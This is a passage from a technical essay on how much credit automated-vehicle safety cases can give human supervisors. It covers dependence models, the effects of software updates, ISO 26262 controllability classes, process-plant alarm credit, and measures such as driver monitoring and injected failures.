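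Suppose supervisors rescue 70 of 100 failures, and engineers then eliminate 60 of those 70 but none of the 30 that supervisors missed. The automation fails 60% less often, but 30 crashes remain, and the supervisors' conditional failure probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.75. This case is extreme because a fix usually also removes missed failures of the same kind, and companies study their crashes too. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training a controller on its monitor's alerts would further reduce the monitor's coverage.

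### When crashes fall anyway

Better automation can reduce crashes even if the supervisor becomes less reliable. If p rises from 0.10 to 0.15 when q halves, crashes still fall by a quarter. If p rises to 0.25, as in the first example, the company can return to one crash per 100,000 miles by lowering q from 0.00005 to 0.00004, provided p stays at 0.25. Once the automation fails less than once per 100,000 miles, the vehicle is safer than it was at the start, even without a supervisor.

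Warnings can also reverse the result. Koopman and Osyk's region 4 depends on automation that recognises a dangerous situation early enough for the supervisor to become attentive again and take over. Suppose the improved automation, with q = 0.00005, gives such a warning before 70% of its failures. If the supervisor misses 5% of the failures with a warning and 25% of those without, then

p = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.11

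and the vehicle crashes once in 182,000 miles, compared with once in 100,000 before the improvement. Warnings before just a quarter of the failures would be enough to bring the crash rate back to its original level.

But supervisors may come to rely on the warnings and get worse at noticing failures that occur without one. In this example, the whole gain disappears if they miss 55% of those failures instead of 25%. The warning also has to come in time, and the last alert in Tempe came too late.

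Another way to limit the rise in p is to act on the supervisor's attention directly. Koopman proposes that cars detect inattention, help drivers stay attentive, and refuse to run the automation for those who do not. This might slow the rise, although gaze reminders alone did not stop drivers on the Volvo test track from watching the obstacle and waiting for the car to act.

### Estimates after a software update

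A coverage figure applies only to the version of the automation it was measured on. Popov and Strigini point out that a checker's coverage cannot even be defined without specifying what it checks, because the checker has to judge both the situation and the main system's response to it. A new version may respond differently on the same roads, which changes what the checker has to judge. In principle, coverage could then take any value from 0 to 1, though they consider the extremes unlikely.

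They accept that coverage can carry over in some cases. Engineers sometimes expose a computer to strong radiation to produce hardware faults faster than cosmic rays would. If the stronger radiation makes faults more frequent without changing their mix, the measured coverage should also apply in normal use. A software update would be comparable only if it reduced every kind of failure in the same proportion and did not affect the supervisor's attention. Engineers would struggle to show this for a neural network because, as Terrosi and colleagues note, retraining leaves no record of changes that they could use directly for verification.

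An update can also break something that used to work. If the new version starts to miss red lights after months of stopping at them, the failures occur where supervisors have stopped looking for them. Total automation failures might still fall, because the update fixed others.

The backup can also become outdated when the system's physical properties change. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) describes simulations of a "shield", a program that overrides a controller's unsafe actions, in a system whose mass and braking force changed. With its old settings, the shield no longer prevented collisions, which occurred mainly when braking was weak and mass was high. There were no collisions once the researchers corrected the settings. Similarly, a supervisor who has learned how late the car normally brakes may need new training after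 an update changes its braking.

A company would still like some credit for miles driven before an update. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old record counts. In their example, the old version has already driven the 69 million fatality-free miles that an assessor with strong prior evidence needs to accept that it is as safe as human drivers. How far the new version must drive without a fatality to support the same claim depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse:

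| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. The assessor had strong evidence of the old version's safety before it drove at all, but only believes that the new version is probably no worse.

For a supervised vehicle, "no worse" has to refer to the automation and the supervisor together. A simulation that shows fewer failures by the software alone does not justify 99% confidence, since the stage 5 controller would have passed that test. A long run of successful updates does not justify it either. Zhao and colleagues warn that a downward trend in failures does not mean every update is an improvement, and that a forecast based on the trend will not reflect a bad update until the next failure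 occurs.

A company can measure the miss rate again after each update, but this takes longer as the automation improves. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 10, the company needs 29 rescues in a row, which take about 580,000 miles instead of 290,000 once q has halved. If the company releases an update every 300,000 miles, it will see about 30 failures with the old version but only 15 with the new one. Even if the supervisor rescues all 15, the company can claim only that the miss rate is below 0.18. It could combine all 45 failures to get a tighter limit, but only by assuming that the update left the miss rate unchanged.

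## How much credit a safety argument can give the supervisor

A company that puts a supervised vehicle on public roads has to choose a conditional failure probability for the supervisor and defend it in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. Credit is the share of automation failures that the company assumes the supervisor will recover from, so a conditional failure probability of 0.1 gives credit for nine in ten. Engineers in the car and chemical industries have credited people in this way for decades, but under conditions that differ from a supervisor's.

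### Controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers using it rate each hazardous event for severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how common the driving situation is) and controllability (how easily the people involved can avoid the harm). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development.

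| Class | Description | Drivers who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the 90% figure from an annex to the standard, and engineers commonly set the boundary for C1 at 99%. If an event could kill someone and the situation is common, a C3 rating leads to ASIL D, C2 to ASIL C and C1 to ASIL B. Credit for the driver therefore relaxes the development requirements rather than being used in a crash calculation.

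Controllability is already a conditional probability, because it concerns what drivers do once the hazardous event has begun. C2 corresponds to a conditional failure probability of at most 0.1, and C1 to at most 0.01, which is the value of k in the running example. The difficulty is knowing which drivers the engineers have in mind. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes an average driver in suitable condition with ordinary training, and adds that the rating will generally rise to C3 at Level 3 and above.

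*Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) identifies three assumptions behind the ratings. The first is that the driver is always in control of the vehicle and responsible for it. The second is that the driver takes part in controlling it the whole time, and so knows what the vehicle and surrounding traffic are doing. The third is that a system that detects its own fault can safely switch itself off, because someone is already driving.

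These assumptions suit an engine controller. In one of Monkhouse's examples, a safety monitor prevents the car from exceeding the driver's requested acceleration by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. The driver already has a foot on the pedal, feels the surge and lifts off. With adaptive cruise control, the driver has to watch the system and know its limits well enough to step in. Lane-keeping assistance weakens the assumptions further, since a driver who needs help to stay in lane has probably already lost track of the situation.

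Engineers usually rate controllability by expert judgement. Monkhouse considers this workable for cars whose controls have barely changed in a century, but automation removes much of the experience that the judgement relies on. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) notes that the standard gives examples of controllable situations but is less clear about how to build the evidence for a rating.

A hazard's rating can depend heavily on how engaged the driver is assumed to be. In research for NHTSA, the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center assessed five hazards of a generic lane-centring system. It rated four hazards ASIL B and one ASIL D for Level 2 systems that ensure the driver stays engaged, but rated all five ASIL D for Level 2 systems that let the driver disengage. Volpe added the second case because of reports that drivers misuse such systems despite the warnings in the owner's manual.

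Keeping a driver's eyes on the road may not be enough to justify the more favourable case. On the Volvo test track, gaze reminders were active throughout, and 72% of drivers avoided the obstacle. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 82%, is below the 90% needed for C2. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, and a car that was never designed to detect the obstacle has not malfunctioned. But Monkhouse notes that ISO 21448, the companion standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, proposes the same risk classes.

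### Operators and alarms in process plants

Chemical plants often rely on an operator to respond to an alarm, for example by closing a valve before a tank overflows. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates these sites, limits how much credit a safety argument can give the operator. HSE's *Control systems* gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly when needed. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, with regular review, may justify 0.01 but nothing lower. The two values match the boundaries of C2 and C1.

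Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company can claim a risk reduction of more than a factor of ten, but it must then treat the alarm, the operator and the connected equipment as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter standard.

Equipment failures count toward the permitted failure probability. In worked examples, *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* puts the equipment's contribution at 0.045 for ordinary control equipment and 0.024 for safety-rated equipment. With ordinary equipment, the total stays within 0.1 only if the operator fails on no more than 5.8% of the occasions when the equipment works. A total of 0.01 is impossible with either type, even if the operator never fails.

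The alarm must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a trade guide from The Petro Solutions, allows the credit of 0.1 only if the two share no transmitters, communication networks or other hardware. If a level sensor sticks at "half full", for example, the controller keeps filling the tank and an alarm that reads the same sensor stays silent, so the operator gets no warning.

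A supervised car rarely meets both conditions. The supervisor's eyes are independent of the cameras, but no alarm prompts the supervisor to act. If the car's software does sound an alert, that alert depends on the same sensors and software that may have caused the failure. HSE also expects each safety alarm to have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, whereas a supervisor may have two seconds to choose between braking and steering. A factor of ten is therefore generous for a supervisor without an alarm.

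There is still a good reason to give a human supervisor some credit. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) calls human response a potentially great safeguard because people can diagnose false alarms and avoid needless shutdowns. Similarly, a supervisor can see that a plastic bag on the motorway does not require an emergency stop.

### What a road-testing safety case has to show

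UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, leaves companies to make their own safety argument. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a non-prescriptive framework that emphasises evidence, including evidence of how well the fallback works. The standard mainly covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a company that tests prototypes with safety drivers needs a separate argument for the test programme.

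Koopman and Osyk propose three claims for such an argument. The supervisor must be alert and able to respond to a failure in time, must manage the failure adequately, and must face a pattern of failures that a person can supervise effectively. The first two claims divide the conditional failure probability into two parts:

P(S | A) = P(too late) + (1 − P(too late)) × P(wrong response | in time)

For example, if supervisors respond too late to 20% of failures and wrongly to 10% of the rest, they fail to handle 28% in total. A company that measures only reaction times would report 20%.

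The third claim depends on the automation, so a company cannot support it with driver records alone. The company also has to show which failures it expects, how often, and how much time each leaves the driver to respond. AVSC's guidance on selecting and training test drivers helps with the first two claims, but following it does not give a company a measured miss rate.

### Four ways to claim credit

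A safety case can give the supervisor no credit, apply a fixed floor to the conditional failure probability, argue for a dependence level, or use a measured value with a confidence bound. In the running example, these lead to very different crash rates:

| Basis for the claim | P(S \| A) | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 1 | 10,000 |
| Floor of 0.1 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Moderate dependence | 0.151 | 66,000 |
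| High dependence | 0.505 | 20,000 |
| Test-track result, 95% upper bound | 0.37 | 27,000 |
| Independence, for comparison | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |

**Giving no credit** means the company treats every automation failure as a crash, so no error in estimating dependence can make the result too optimistic. MITRE's *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles from Design to Deployment* (2021) gives some support for this caution, warning that systems that rely on human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones because drivers need time to understand the situation and lack formal training on the system. That warning fits ordinary drivers better than trained test drivers. Giving no credit is still not the worst case, because it leaves out crashes that supervisors cause by intervening.

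The main objection to giving no credit is that supervisors do prevent crashes. At the test-track miss rate, they would prevent 72 of the 100 crashes that the no-credit calculation predicts in a million miles. Ignoring this can lead a company to choose the less safe car. Suppose it compares a supervised car, whose automation fails once in 10,000 miles, with an unsupervised car that fails once in 12,000. With no credit, the unsupervised car looks safer, although the supervised car would crash only once in 36,000 miles. The company would also have no reason, within the safety case, to spend money on training or monitoring supervisors.

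A no-credit rule would also rule out road testing for most prototypes. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* compares these prototypes with teenage learners, who also drive on public roads with an adult beside them. Nobody expects that supervision to be perfect, and deciding how much risk people should tolerate requires a realistic estimate of it.

Under a **fixed floor**, the company may not assume a conditional failure probability below 0.1, regardless of its other evidence. (Floors in nuclear analysis instead apply to several human errors combined.) Like a beta factor, a floor is easy to audit and prevents the company from predicting one crash per million miles. However, the company may start to treat 0.1 as an estimate, which would be far too optimistic if supervisors miss as many failures as the Volvo drivers did. The company also gets no credit for improving supervision beyond nine rescues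 in ten.

An analyst can assign a dependence level and give reasons for it before any testing, and a reviewer can dispute each reason. The analyst might argue for high dependence because the car gives no alert, leaves the supervisor two seconds to respond and has driven smoothly for months. A reviewer who gives more weight to the supervisor's direct view of the road might prefer moderate dependence. Without records of real failures, neither can prove the other wrong.

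**A measured value with a confidence bound** is the only one of the four that uses supervisors' actual performance. The bound matters because samples are small. If a company stages a failure for 30 of its drivers and two miss it, the observed miss rate is 0.067, or an estimated one crash per 150,000 miles. The 95% upper bound is 0.195, or one crash per 51,000 miles.

Shinde and colleagues propose a similar rule for the automatic fallback systems of driverless vehicles, and it would suit human supervisors equally well. They accept a success rate as evidence only if the company also states the operating conditions, the type of fault, the time limit, what counts as failure and the sample size, and bases its claim on the lower confidence bound for success.

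These conditions also show where the credit stops. Suppose the 30 drivers faced types of failure that make up 80% of what the automation does wrong. The company could claim 0.195 for those and give no credit for the untested 20%:

P(S | A) = 0.8 × 0.195 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.356

The vehicle's calculated crash rate would then be one per 28,000 miles. This rate may be too pessimistic, and the tests take time and are no longer valid when the software changes. But the company knows it can earn more credit by testing the remaining types of failure or more drivers.

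### Measures that reduce dependence

A company can also try to make supervisors more reliable during automation failures. In the table, u is again the supervisor's failure probability without the automation's influence, and d is how much that influence adds to it.

| Measure | What it changes in the model |
|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Lowers the part of d that comes from looking away |
| Early warnings | Lower d for failures that the automation recognises |
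| Separate sensing | Lowers d where the automation is blind, and so Cov(θA, d) |
| Training with injected failures | Lowers d by reducing misplaced trust; practice may also lower u |
| Shorter shifts | Lower the parts of u and d that come from fatigue |
| A second operator | Adds a factor for the second person also missing the failure |

The evidence for driver monitoring mostly concerns attention. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) filmed seven people acting as safety drivers over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. Their software compared each person's head direction with the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. It rated attention as low in 10 of 25 cases, and attention fell as people grew used to the technology. The software rated the cases relative to one another, and nobody had to prevent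 a crash, so the ratings are not miss rates.

The monitor also has a shared-sensor problem that plant engineers would recognise, because it takes its list of vehicles and pedestrians from the car's own cameras and lidar. If the car misses a pedestrian, the monitor does not check whether the supervisor has looked at that person.

The Volvo experiments give a rough idea of what better gaze monitoring could achieve. In the third experiment, about six of the drivers who crashed had glanced away shortly beforehand. If a perfect monitor had prevented those crashes, the miss rate would have fallen from 27% to 17%. The other ten drivers who crashed needed something that changed their expectations.

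Warnings can do that if they come early enough. Volpe's researchers cite a study in which disengaged drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration, and others in which drivers took about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. A driver given a two-second warning might therefore start steering before understanding what is wrong. The automation also cannot warn of an obstacle it has not detected.

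A collision warning with its own radar and software could address that gap by alerting the supervisor to a lorry that the main system has missed. Plant engineers require this kind of separation for safety alarms, and the principle is well established in plants, but its benefit to a supervisor in a car still needs to be measured. If the separate system also brakes, it becomes a third channel with its own conditional failure probability. The system also has to stay switched on, whereas the factory braking in the Tempe car was switched off.

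Training with injected failures deliberately makes the car misbehave, under safe conditions, so that supervisors keep expecting trouble. A single failure may not be enough, since some drivers on the Volvo track still hit the bag after the earlier drift. Regular injections might work better, and they would also produce measurements. With one every 1,000 miles, a company would see 299 failures in 299,000 miles instead of 3 million miles. These failures count as evidence only if supervisors cannot tell them from real ones and they resemble the failures that matter.

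Shorter shifts should reduce fatigue, but they are unlikely to be enough by themselves. The Volvo drivers had supervised for only half an hour, and a break does not undo trust that a supervisor has built up over months.

A second operator helps most if the two fail independently, which is unlikely. Both see the same road, have watched the same smooth driving and work for the same managers, and each may assume the other is watching. HSE similarly tells plant engineers to consider common causes of failure when protective systems share personnel or procedures.

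Suppose each person alone would miss 28% of automation failures. That starting value already includes the automation's influence on both of them. Applying THERP's levels to the second person's dependence on the first gives:

| Second person's dependence on the first | Both miss the failure | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.078 | 128,000 |
| Moderate | 0.107 | 93,000 |
| High | 0.179 | 56,000 |
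| Complete | 0.28 | 36,000 |

Even with high dependence, the second person prevents more than a third of the remaining crashes. But the calculation assumes that this person can stop the car. Without a brake pedal, he or she can only shout, and the driver needs time to react.
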